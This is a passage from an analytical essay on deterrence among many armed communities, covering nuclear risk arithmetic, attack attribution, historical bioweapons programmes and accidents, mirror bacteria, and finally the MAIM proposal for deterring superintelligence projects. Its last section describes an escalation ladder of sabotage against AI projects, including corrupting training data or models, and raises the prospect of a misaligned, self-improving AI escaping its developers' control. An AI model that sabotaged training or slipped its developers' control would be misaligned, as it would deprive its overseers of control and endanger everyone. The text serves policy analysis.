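Nobody knows the true annual risk of nuclear war for a single pair. Bailo and Goldsmith's data cover a combined 1,115 years across all pairs of nuclear states, with no nuclear war. If the risk for each pair were 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the figure in the table, there would still be a one in three chance of seeing no war over that period. At that level of risk, a world of fifty holders would have a 71% chance of a nuclear war each year. The peaceful record is therefore too short to show that such a world would be safe.

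The table may well exaggerate the danger, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, observes that Bolivia and Bhutan stay at peace because they hardly deal with each other. If each of two hundred communities had only four serious rivals, there would be 400 dangerous pairs instead of 19,900, and the annual risk would be 0.4%. The risk would then grow in proportion to the number of holders rather than its square. Whether this applies depends on the weapon's range. Rivals are mostly neighbours when weapons have a short range, but communities that share no border can become enemies when a weapon reaches everywhere.

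The table may also understate the danger, since newcomers may be less careful than the states that spent years building the first bombs. In a large enough group, the least responsible members can account for most of the risk. Suppose that 198 of the two hundred holders are as reliable as the table assumes, but two are reckless, and any pair that includes one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. This affects only 397 pairs, but it raises the annual risk from 18% to about 45%.

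One failure can also lead to others. In 1914 the Austrian quarrel with Serbia spread through alliances and war plans. Cimbala notes that the tsar thought he could mobilise only part of his army, but his general staff had no plan for this, and the full mobilisation that followed hurried Germany into mobilising too. If wars cluster like this, more years will pass without war than the table implies, but the wars that do occur will involve many more communities.

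A community that releases a weapon able to kill everyone harms all the others, not only the one it quarrelled with. The risk from such weapons therefore depends on how many communities hold them and how likely each is to use them or lose control of them, rather than on the number of pairs of communities. Even a holder with no enemies adds to the risk.

### Attribution among many suspects

This arithmetic depends on the victim of an attack knowing whom to punish. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American military networks and took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and designs for a NASA Mars orbiter. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the United States did not retaliate for the breach, later called Titan Rain, because it was difficult to establish who was responsible.

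The number of suspects matters as much as the quality of the evidence. Suppose investigators start with n equally likely suspects, then find evidence that is 20 times more likely if one particular suspect is guilty than if any other is. Their confidence that this suspect is guilty is then 20 ÷ (20 + n − 1).

| Suspects | Confidence in the leading suspect | Strength of evidence needed for 90% confidence |
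|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 9 times likelier |
| 9 | 71% | 72 times likelier |
| 50 | 29% | 441 times likelier |
| 200 | 9% | 1,791 times likelier |

Evidence that would justify retaliation between two rivals is more likely to be wrong than right among fifty. A victim that must be at least 50% sure before retaliating can act if there are 21 or fewer suspects, but not if there are more. An attacker who understands this knows he is safe when there are more than 21 suspects, even if the evidence points to him.

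A ruthless victim could punish the leading suspect anyway. With fifty suspects, this would hit the right community 29% of the time, which is enough to deter an attack worth 10, given the earlier figures for damage and resolve. But 71% of the time the victim would destroy an innocent community, and could expect it to retaliate. Few governments would carry out such a threat, and their neighbours would have good reason to stop any that seemed ready to.

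The table leaves out how suspects affect one another's behaviour. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender wants to punish only the guilty but sees an imperfect signal of who attacked, and may retaliate against one or more suspects. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of punishment, so they attack more too.

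The effect can be large. Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and the evidence is 20 times as likely if B attacked as if A did. If both were equally likely to attack beforehand, the defender is 95% sure that B did it. Now suppose A becomes more aggressive and is nine times as likely to attack as B. The same evidence makes the defender only 69% sure, since 20 ÷ (20 + 9) = 0.69. A defender who requires 75% certainty will no longer punish B, which B can exploit. In a world of two hundred communities, one that is known to be very aggressive could shield many less aggressive ones from punishment.

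Better detection can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves when the defender gets better at identifying who is behind the attacks it already detects, or has fewer false alarms. It can weaken when the defender detects more attacks that are hard to trace, or waits for too much certainty before retaliating. For example, a defender might retaliate at 71% confidence and hit the guilty party in 71% of cases. If new forensic methods then give it complete proof in 30% of cases, and it decides to wait for proof, it no longer punishes the innocent. But the chance that a guilty party is punished falls from 71% to 30%, which may be too low to deter.

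*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) advises the United States to retaliate hard when the source of an attack is clear and to hold back when it is not. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* warns that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other countries to attack and risks punishing the wrong country. Holding back is sensible after data theft, which a country can survive without responding. But if the weapon could destroy a community, holding back may leave a successful anonymous attacker free to choose its next victim.

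### Wars that a third party starts

An attacker who can hide can also put the blame on someone else. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* opens with a scenario in which thieves steal plans for a new fighter jet from an American contractor. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other attackers could easily have made it look that way. If the victim of a more serious attack retaliated against the wrong country, it could start a catalytic war. In 2008, a prisoner's hoax call to Pakistan's president brought two nuclear states closer to such a war.

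A unit veto system makes this tactic more attractive. A community that attacks a rival openly can expect to be destroyed, but if it can persuade two rivals to destroy each other, it doesn't have to fire at either. Nine holders form 36 pairs, and any of the seven outsiders might set a given pair fighting, which makes 252 combinations of pair and outsider. With fifty holders there are 58,800, and with two hundred there are nearly four million. Most outsiders would have no motive, but the victim of an attack cannot be sure which ones do.

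Even occasional deception makes all evidence less reliable. In the earlier example with two suspects and evidence of strength 20, confidence was 95%. If attackers plant convincing false evidence against the other suspect in one attack out of four, confidence drops to 71%, the same as with nine suspects and no deception. Victims then have to doubt even true evidence, and a guilty community can claim it was framed.

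A third party may also start a war openly. Cimbala points out that in 1973 Egypt and Israel drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a crisis that carried a credible threat of war. The superpowers did not fight, so Waltz was right about the outcome when he argued that allies could not drag them into fighting each other. But a small community with a powerful protector may take risks that it would avoid on its own.

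The best protection against a catalytic war is time to check who attacked. A community whose weapons can survive an attack can wait a week for investigators, and a direct line to the accused may clear up a forgery in an hour. Communities with small, exposed arsenals risk losing them if they wait. A promise to retaliate quickly deters a known enemy but makes it easier for an unknown one to start a war.

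### Colonies too far apart to police

Communities on different planets or around different stars would be the most extreme case of a world without an enforcer. In 2018 the philosopher Phil Torres argued that neither a common government nor deterrence could keep the peace among them. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains the argument, which starts from Hobbes's view that people without a ruler fight over scarce resources, out of fear for their safety, and for reputation. Peace between colonies would therefore need an interstellar ruler, which Torres thinks is impossible. Settling space would then risk a catastrophic war, so Torres concludes that any delay in settling it is desirable.

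Torres gives three reasons why the colonies could not be governed. People in different environments would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species that barely understood one another. The distances would be too great for shared institutions, and messages would arrive late or not at all. The colonies might also build very long-range weapons, such as devices that focus a star's light into a beam. Torres thinks these differences, delays and weapons would also make deterrence unreliable. In one of Torres's scenarios, a colony wants to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. The threat of retaliation would not deter it, because its plan includes its own destruction.

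Milan Ćirković rejects nearly all of this in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, so beings that had redesigned themselves or lived as software would have little reason to keep it. He accuses Torres of lumping together very different distances. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System, and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. They take many thousands of years only when crossing a whole galaxy.

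Ćirković also doubts that interstellar war would be practical. Attackers would have to bring everything with them over vast distances, while defenders could prepare at home and destroy whatever the attackers hoped to steal. Anyone who wants resources could get them from the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. He also calculates that a weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by pulling its stars apart would have to convert the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and would take at least ten million years to work.

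Danaher leans towards Ćirković's side but gives no final verdict. He thinks distance would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also objects to arguments that string together unlikely possibilities until they reach a disaster. He suggests that people who reason this way are the most likely to attack first against a danger that may not exist.

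Torres's claim that government cannot work between distant stars is well supported, because an enforcer that hears of a violation 200 years late cannot prevent it. The claim fails within the Solar System, since governments ruled large territories for centuries with communication delays of weeks or months, and inspectors could live in each colony.

Deterrence over such distances is weak, as Torres says, but so is the reason to attack. Suppose a colony strikes a neighbour 200 light years away with a light-speed beam. The beam arrives after 200 years, and retaliation after 400 at the earliest. If the attackers discount the future by 1% a year, an expected loss of 90 units is worth 1.6 to them today and a gain of 10 is worth 1.3. The loss was nine times the gain before discounting and is now only slightly larger. But if the attack takes resources worth even 2 units to launch, it is not worth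 making even without the threat of retaliation. War for profit makes little sense at that range, as Ćirković and Danaher argue.

They are a weaker answer to fear, which is a different motive. A colony that believes its neighbour may one day be able to destroy it without warning could strike first even if it wants nothing the neighbour owns. Redesigning human nature would not remove this motive, because under anarchy as Waltz describes it, peaceful software minds would be as insecure as aggressive humans. Silence between colonies would make the fear worse, because neither could check what the other was building.

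Much therefore depends on whether anyone can build a weapon that is cheap, fast and hard to stop over interstellar distances. Ćirković's calculation rules out destroying a galaxy, but destroying a single colony would take far less energy. Commenters on *Space settlement and the time of perils* disagree about lasers. One thinks they would favor whoever strikes first, while another cites an estimate that they become ineffective beyond about one light second, roughly the distance to the Moon. Hostile software would need no such weapon because it can travel by radio, although a colony that refused to listen might escape it.

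Inside the Solar System, the danger is more like the danger on Earth. The post quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who expects the Solar System to resemble "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs" until weapons become fast enough to make up for the greater distances. Until then, the colonies would have warning of an attack and time to prepare, which communities on one planet don't have against a missile that arrives in half an hour.

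Ćirković also argues that if diversity leads to war, governments would have to suppress it on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach, and he regards such suppression as worse than the danger of war. He is right that Torres's reasoning extends to Earth, but an enforcer such as Alexander's UniGov could stop communities from building a particular weapon without making them alike. Torres would need a further argument to show that peace requires uniformity, as would Ćirković to show that a weapons inspectorate would inevitably grow into the repressive government he fears.

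## Pathogens that cannot be traced or recalled

A missile can be traced to its launch site, and poison gas thins out as it drifts, but a disease can spread for days or weeks before doctors notice anything unusual. By then, whoever released it may be in another country. Pathogens also differ in how easily they spread between people, which matters for deterrence. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attack with it mostly harms the people first exposed, whereas influenza infects more people as it travels, and nobody who releases it can limit or recall it.

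Threats may still deter a biological attack if everyone would know who launched it. In an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton 2024), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis recalls that during the Gulf War of 1990–91 the United States made veiled threats to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American forces. Iraq had biological warheads but did not fire them. Saddam Hussein may have had other reasons for holding back, but he could not have expected to hide who had launched an Iraqi missile.

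### An arsenal that nobody knew about

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it would give up its offensive biological weapons. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes what followed. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972, and Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final wording with the United States. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, it banned governments from developing or holding the weapons, but it too had no enforcer, and it had no inspectors.

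The Soviet government set up a large biological weapons programme at about the time President Richard Nixon closed the American one, as Zilinskas explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). It ran for nearly two decades in breach of the Convention. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two civilian ministries and the pharmaceutical organisation Biopreparat. Outsiders learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

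This arsenal could not deter anyone because, as Lewis puts it, you cannot deter adversaries with a weapon they do not believe you have. A government need not formally announce its weapons. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, but its neighbours believe it has them. Hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew what Biopreparat was doing, so the programme exposed Soviet citizens to accidents without protecting them. The secrecy also kept other countries from threatening Moscow over laboratories they had not found.

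A supporter of mutual deterrence could blame the Biological Weapons Convention for this secrecy, because once it had outlawed the weapons, no government could reveal its own without admitting a breach. Yarvin's Patchwork has no such rule, so a community could announce its pathogens and hope to deter attacks. It might still keep them secret, since an announcement would make it a leading suspect in any later outbreak and make a covert attack harder to carry out.

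False beliefs about a secret arsenal can be dangerous, even though one may have helped to restrain Hitler. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who condemn an American deception campaign of the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a clandestine US biological programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never really gave up their biological weapons, and that belief helped drive the Soviet programme.

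Suspicion often falls on the innocent too. Paxton cites a survey by W. Seth Carus of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons in the century after 1915. Carus concluded that 23 of them had, or probably had, a programme at some time, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Striking every suspect would therefore have hit 21 countries without a programme. Another contributor, Tristan Volpe, attributes part of the difficulty to how closely military and civilian biology are intertwined and how much they look alike. Even a government that lets visitors in may therefore struggle to prove its innocence.

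A government may not fully control its own secret programme either. Lewis's example is Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological programme, which fell far short of its goals and suffered from large-scale fraud. He suspects that such a poorly supervised programme might continue even after threats had persuaded the government to stop.

### The anthrax letters

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. According to the Justice Department, they killed five people and made 17 others ill. The letters carried Islamist slogans, and within weeks an American television network reported evidence that seemed to link the spores to Iraq. The evidence was wrong, and if the United States had retaliated against the first plausible suspect, it would have attacked a country that had nothing to do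 with the letters.

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks took years, partly because scientists had to invent the methods as they went. According to the official summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), the limits of the science at first prevented investigators from finding out who was responsible. By 2007 they had traced the spores to a single batch that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had made and looked after. In August 2008 officials announced that they had been about to charge Ivins when he killed himself, as The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation* recounts. The government closed the case on 19 February 2010 and found that he had acted alone.

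Investigators had also pursued the wrong man. In 2002 the US attorney general publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why investigators eliminated him as a suspect.

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the laboratory work. Their committee reported in February 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account, but that science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters had come from. The FBI and the Justice Department answered that their case had never rested on science alone, but no court ever tested that case because Ivins had died.

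The seven years between the letters and the announcement weaken deterrence less than the remaining doubt does. Suppose an attacker discounts future losses by 10% a year. A loss of 90 that arrives after seven years is worth about 46 to him today, which still far outweighs a gain of 10. Now suppose he faces a 50% chance of being identified and, if identified, a 90% chance of retaliation that would do damage of 100. His expected loss is 45. If the evidence is so disputed that the victim's allies refuse to help, and the chance of retaliation drops to 15%, his expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than his gain, so he attacks.

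The FBI could also question American scientists, search their homes and read their laboratory notebooks. More than a hundred people had had access to the batch that Ivins looked after, so tracing the spores to it did not identify the culprit. In a world of independent communities, a victim would have to investigate the people with access inside a foreign laboratory, whose owners would have strong reasons to keep investigators out.

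### Outbreaks that nobody decided to start

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A senior scientist who later defected said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant within a year but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the story about meat believable. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson confirmed it by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release.

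Like the gas release at Bari, this was an accident with material that a government kept in preparation for war, and threats could not have prevented it.

In 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared from circulation about twenty years earlier turned up in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Influenza viruses change constantly, but this one was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so it had probably spent the years between in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or a trial of a live vaccine may have gone wrong. A 2015 review by Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall found the vaccine explanation more likely than a simple laboratory accident, and found little evidence of a deliberate release. Neither government accepted blame. Punishing either would have meant threatening a nuclear power over a mistake it may not have made.

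The victim of a missile or gas attack knows it was attacked, but investigators of a disease outbreak must first work out whether it was deliberate. Suppose that one unusual outbreak in a hundred is deliberate, and that investigators find evidence 20 times as likely in a deliberate outbreak as in any other kind. The chance that this outbreak was deliberate is then 20 ÷ (20 + 99), or about 17%. To be 90% sure, they would need evidence almost 900 times as likely in a deliberate outbreak, and they would still not know who was behind it.

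COVID-19 shows how long the origin of a pathogen can remain in dispute. The two main explanations are that the virus passed to people from animals sold at a market in Wuhan, and that it escaped during research in the same city. In January 2025 the CIA said it thought a research-related origin was more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said the available evidence leaned towards an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the necessary data. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), still called the origin contested in August 2026, more than six years after the virus appeared.

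COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, and investigators still disagree about its origin despite strong incentives to find it. The pandemic was not a failure of deterrence, since American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. But an attacker might reasonably expect to stay hidden for at least as long as the origin of COVID-19 has. He could not be certain, because a deliberate attack also needs plans, money and helpers, which could expose him. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years until its own scientists exposed it.

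#### Could threats make laboratories more careful?

Punishment might still reduce accidents by giving laboratories a reason to be careful. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues hope that better attribution will show people that mishandling pathogens has consequences. Suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance of a serious escape each year and can halve it by spending 1 unit a year on equipment and training. If every escape brings a penalty of 300 units, the spending avoids an expected loss of 1% × 300 = 3 units a year and is worthwhile. If investigators trace only one escape in ten, the spending avoids an expected loss of only 0.3 units, and a laboratory that considers only its own costs will not make the investment.

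The same penalty gives the laboratory a reason to hide an escape. It loses 300 if it reports the escape, but its expected loss is only 10% × 300 = 30 if it says nothing. Silence is particularly harmful with an infectious disease, because doctors may lose the days in which they could have contained it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that China was slow to report COVID-19 for reasons of this kind, since a government that discloses an outbreak suffers economically and politically. A community could punish concealment much more heavily than an honest accident, but it would still have to discover the concealed accidents, which was the original problem. Inspectors who can visit before anything goes wrong do not depend on tracing the source afterwards.

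### Mirror bacteria

The large molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. In all known organisms, proteins consist mainly of left-handed building blocks and DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against doing so unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Immune systems work largely by recognising the shapes of molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against reversed ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. The group, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, thought such bacteria could kill people on a vast scale and spread through many ecosystems.

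They also thought the technology was probably at least ten years away. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the warning, and much of the argument moved to where researchers should stop. The body breaks down single mirror-image molecules slowly, which could make them good medicines. Some chemists objected that mirror organisms were a distant prospect and that broad limits would hold back harmless work.

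Related research has advanced quickly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that in July 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from known chemicals, that could grow, copy its genome and divide. It was not a mirror cell, but mirror bacteria had seemed remote partly because it was hard to build any cell from non-living parts.

Once a self-spreading agent is loose, its owner cannot offer to stop it, so he and his victims have nothing to bargain over. If the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria is right, there might also be no one left able to retaliate, and no reason to do so. The attacker would face the same bacteria as everyone else, so the threat of additional punishment would hardly affect his choice.

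The scientists who signed the warning gave up a research goal without being threatened, because they could see that they would share in the harm. Such restraint can work well in a small field where everyone knows the danger, but it needs every capable group to agree. If fifty groups could make such an organism and each independently had a 98% chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them would abstain would be only about 36%.

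### Would fear of infection stop an attacker?

In an essay in Paxton's collection, the philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal think that shared danger can provide much of the deterrence against an attack. They discuss engineered pathogens that would be highly lethal, highly infectious and able to evade immunity. A government that released one on the other side of the world would soon see it infect its own citizens and leaders, an effect usually called blowback.

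Curran and Eyal argue that if no sensible government would release such a pathogen, no other government will believe a threat to release it, so the weapon has no value as a deterrent. A country whose rival has one does not need its own, so an arms race is pointless. Owning one brings only the risk of accident or theft. They therefore propose telling all governments this through bodies such as the World Health Organization, so that each knows the others know it too.

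In terms of the inequality, blowback adds a cost B that the attacker pays whether or not anyone identifies him. He holds back when

B + a × r × D > G

If B is 100 and the gain is 10, he holds back even when he is certain to escape detection. This is a strength of the argument, because identification is the weakest part of biological deterrence. But it also means that a community cannot rely on these pathogens for protection, as Waltz wanted states to rely on nuclear weapons, because its neighbours have good reason to disbelieve the threat to use them.

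The most serious objection, which Curran and Eyal raise themselves, is that a government might vaccinate its own people before the attack. They reply that a vaccine that worked in 97% of cases could still leave 3% of the attacker's citizens and leaders dead, or 1.5 million people in a country of 50 million. But they concede that this reply fails if the vaccine is good enough. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from an attack and expects to lose 9 from retaliation, which is too little to deter him by itself. If he also expects to lose 3 from blowback, the total loss is 12 and he holds back. If a better vaccine cuts the loss from blowback to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and he attacks. Curran and Eyal conclude that beyond a certain point, better vaccines make an attack more likely.

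Curran and Eyal doubt that a government could secretly develop a vaccine against an unknown disease and give it to a whole population. This is persuasive for a large country, where millions of people would notice the injections, but less so for the small communities in Patchwork. A realm of five thousand people could vaccinate everyone in a few days and call it a flu shot. It could also close its borders for a year if it had stored enough food. Curran and Eyal mention islands and governments able to impose long shutdowns as possible exceptions, and a world of tens of thousands of communities would contain many of both.

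Blowback also deters only attackers who have a future to protect. Curran and Eyal accept that a government facing the extermination of its people might release a pathogen that would kill 3% of them. For such a government, G is close to everything it has. Some terrorists want to die or to take as many people as possible with them, and Lewis adds that terrorist groups usually want credit for an attack, so the prospect of being identified may even attract them. In another essay in the collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane conclude that the best way to stop non-state groups is to limit their ability to do catastrophic harm, which means restricting their access to the means of attack rather than deterring them.

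A government might try to make an unbelievable threat believable by appearing reckless, or by building a mechanism that would release the pathogen automatically if someone attacked. Curran and Eyal think that a government would have to make damaging mistakes for years to earn a reputation for recklessness. An automatic mechanism could kill its owner after a false alarm, so the owner would want a way to switch it off, and rivals who knew about the switch would doubt the threat again. A prudent government is therefore unlikely to try either method, but these arguments are less reassuring about a government that already has a reputation for recklessness.

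### Tracing an engineered pathogen

Better forensic science would help against attackers who depend on staying hidden. Laboratories that alter genes each have preferred building blocks and ways of joining pieces of DNA, which a computer program can learn to recognise. The clearest measurement that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite is from a 2020 competition, in which a program named the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered DNA sequences. In 2026 other researchers reported that PlasmidGPT, a newer model they had trained on more than 153,000 such sequences, could also recognise patterns associated with particular laboratories.

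The score of 81.9% is impressive because the program had to choose among more than a thousand laboratories. But the sequences were plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use as everyday tools, not dangerous pathogens. Such a program can also identify only laboratories whose work was in its training data. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the data would have to grow ten to a hundred times to cover them. If the collection covered only 60% of the laboratories that might be responsible, a program that was right 81.9% of the time within it would be right only 49% of the time overall, and it would identify the wrong laboratory about half the time if it always named its best match.

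Even an accurate program would leave other gaps. A pathogen taken from nature may carry no marks of engineering. An attacker may steal a sample from someone else's laboratory. In the anthrax case, the spores led investigators to a place where many people had worked. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also say it is not yet clear whether AI tools could mask a designer's habits, or whether investigators could trace a pathogen designed entirely by AI.

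Lewis is cautiously hopeful about the contest between tracing pathogens and hiding their origin. Even if attackers can win it, they have to spend time and money on concealment, may have to accept a less effective weapon, and cannot be sure which methods the defenders have kept secret. He calls this "deterrence by difficulty". But he estimates that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by only 10% to 25%. Attribution cannot deter anyone who attacks openly or wants to be known, and he thinks covert attack accounts for about half of the motive for having the weapons. He thinks attribution would remove at best half of that covert motive, which gives the upper figure. The numbers are a personal judgement, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

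Attribution would also protect some communities more than others. Lewis notes that the United States could retaliate without showing anyone its evidence, whereas a weaker victim has to persuade others to act for it. They will want to see proof and may distrust whoever supplies it. Since 1987 the United Nations has had a procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, but according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, nobody has used it for a biological one.

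### Why American planners want more than punishment

Two American institutions published large studies of biological deterrence in 2026. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) appeared in March, after interviews and two workshops with officials and experts in 2025. It finds that the United States has no comprehensive strategy for deterring biological attacks and that the Department of Defense cannot deter them alone. It recommends that the rest of the government take part.

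Diane DiEuliis and James Giordano (2026) argue in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that denial is necessary but too slow to be enough. A new pathogen may escape early detection, and soldiers and civilians fall ill while vaccines and medicines are being made and distributed. They would add "disruption", or interfering with a rival's programme through intelligence work, export controls, sanctions and cyber operations, and "diminishment", or gradually reducing the rival's capacity to build biological weapons. They also want clear policies on diplomatic, economic or military responses to an attack.

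Much of this aims to stop rivals from acquiring the weapons, not just from using them. It resembles a global restriction that one powerful country and its allies enforce on others without their consent. DiEuliis and Giordano admit that such pressure could drive programmes further into hiding or obstruct useful research. The Soviet record suggests that driving programmes into hiding is a serious danger, since hidden programmes are harder to deter and inspect.

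The Belfer Center's study has a different emphasis. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues agree that punishment is insufficient because attribution may be slow or disputed, and because attackers may be private groups or governments willing to take large risks. They also think that denial alone will fail, since knowledge and equipment are spreading and attackers need to find only one gap. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which means limiting the damage and recovering so quickly that an attack achieves little. Among their recommendations are:

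- a national system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and hospital samples
- a permanent service for tracing engineered pathogens, with a library of laboratories' genetic habits
- a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government can call on in an emergency
- emergency arrangements for clinical trials, and stocks of prototype vaccines
- compulsory checks on people who order synthetic DNA, and on what they order
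- safety tests for advanced AI models before release, to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon.

Resilience in this sense works mostly like deterrence by denial, because it reduces what an attacker can hope to gain. It also limits the damage from accidents and natural outbreaks, which is the strongest reason to prefer it when the origin of an outbreak may never be known.

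Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, another contributor to Paxton's collection, is sceptical of strategies that rely on convincing attackers they will fail. She argues that defences against biological weapons are generally weak, and that governments and terrorists who notice this may find the weapons more attractive. She would instead emphasise how costly and difficult the weapons are to develop. Her criticism also applies to resilience if governments announce it before they build it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the United States as reducing its resilience. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including money for disease monitoring, although a court blocked some of the cuts. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, which makes it harder to obtain samples and data from abroad.

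Resilience would protect communities unequally. A rich one could afford monitoring, air filtration and rapid vaccines, while its poor neighbour would remain as exposed as Ethiopia was to Italian gas. Good protection would also make the rich community less afraid that a pathogen it released would spread back to its own people.

Both studies advise a country with thousands of nuclear warheads and the world's largest intelligence services, and neither concludes that it can rely on retaliation. A small community would have much less to threaten with and much less chance of finding the culprit. Several of the Belfer Center's remedies are rules with compulsory checks, though they would bind only people and companies in the United States. A buyer turned away by an American DNA supplier could try one in a country without such a rule, so the study also calls for common international standards and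 talks with China.

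## Threatening sabotage to stop a race to superintelligence

The American planners who want to disrupt foreign biological weapons programmes would act before anyone had used a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, proposes that the great powers treat each other's most ambitious AI projects in much the same way. Its concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

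The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any one state from seeking AI dominance. A government that alone had superintelligence might learn to track every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, which would take away its rivals' second-strike capability. It might also lose control of the system, and a misaligned AI that powerful would endanger the rivals as much as the government that built it. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

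Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They also think a state that ran this process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

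### From spying to missiles

The threat is a ladder of actions, which they call maiming attacks once they go beyond spying:

1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
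4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres or the power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are so vulnerable to attack. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres, and nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Sabotage is also easy to disguise, since training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons.

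They deny urging anyone to attack, and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. But they also recommend that governments build up their means of attack. One measure of progress they suggest is the number of serious, undiscovered software flaws that could cripple a major AI project.

Their other recommendations are meant to keep the stand-off from escalating. Governments should tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The agreement not to fortify is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Rivals could also admit inspectors. These might one day be AI systems that report only whether a site is producing a forbidden model, which would protect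 commercial and military secrets.

### A restriction that rivals enforce

Waltz wanted states to hold nuclear weapons and be afraid to use them, whereas MAIM is meant to stop states from acquiring superintelligence at all, so its attacks are preventive strikes. It amounts to a global restriction without a common enforcer, in which spies inspect and whichever rival acts first enforces. If it worked, it would be evidence that rivals can police a ban on each other, but little evidence of whether communities that all had superintelligence could live in peace.

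In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept most of this. They say nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

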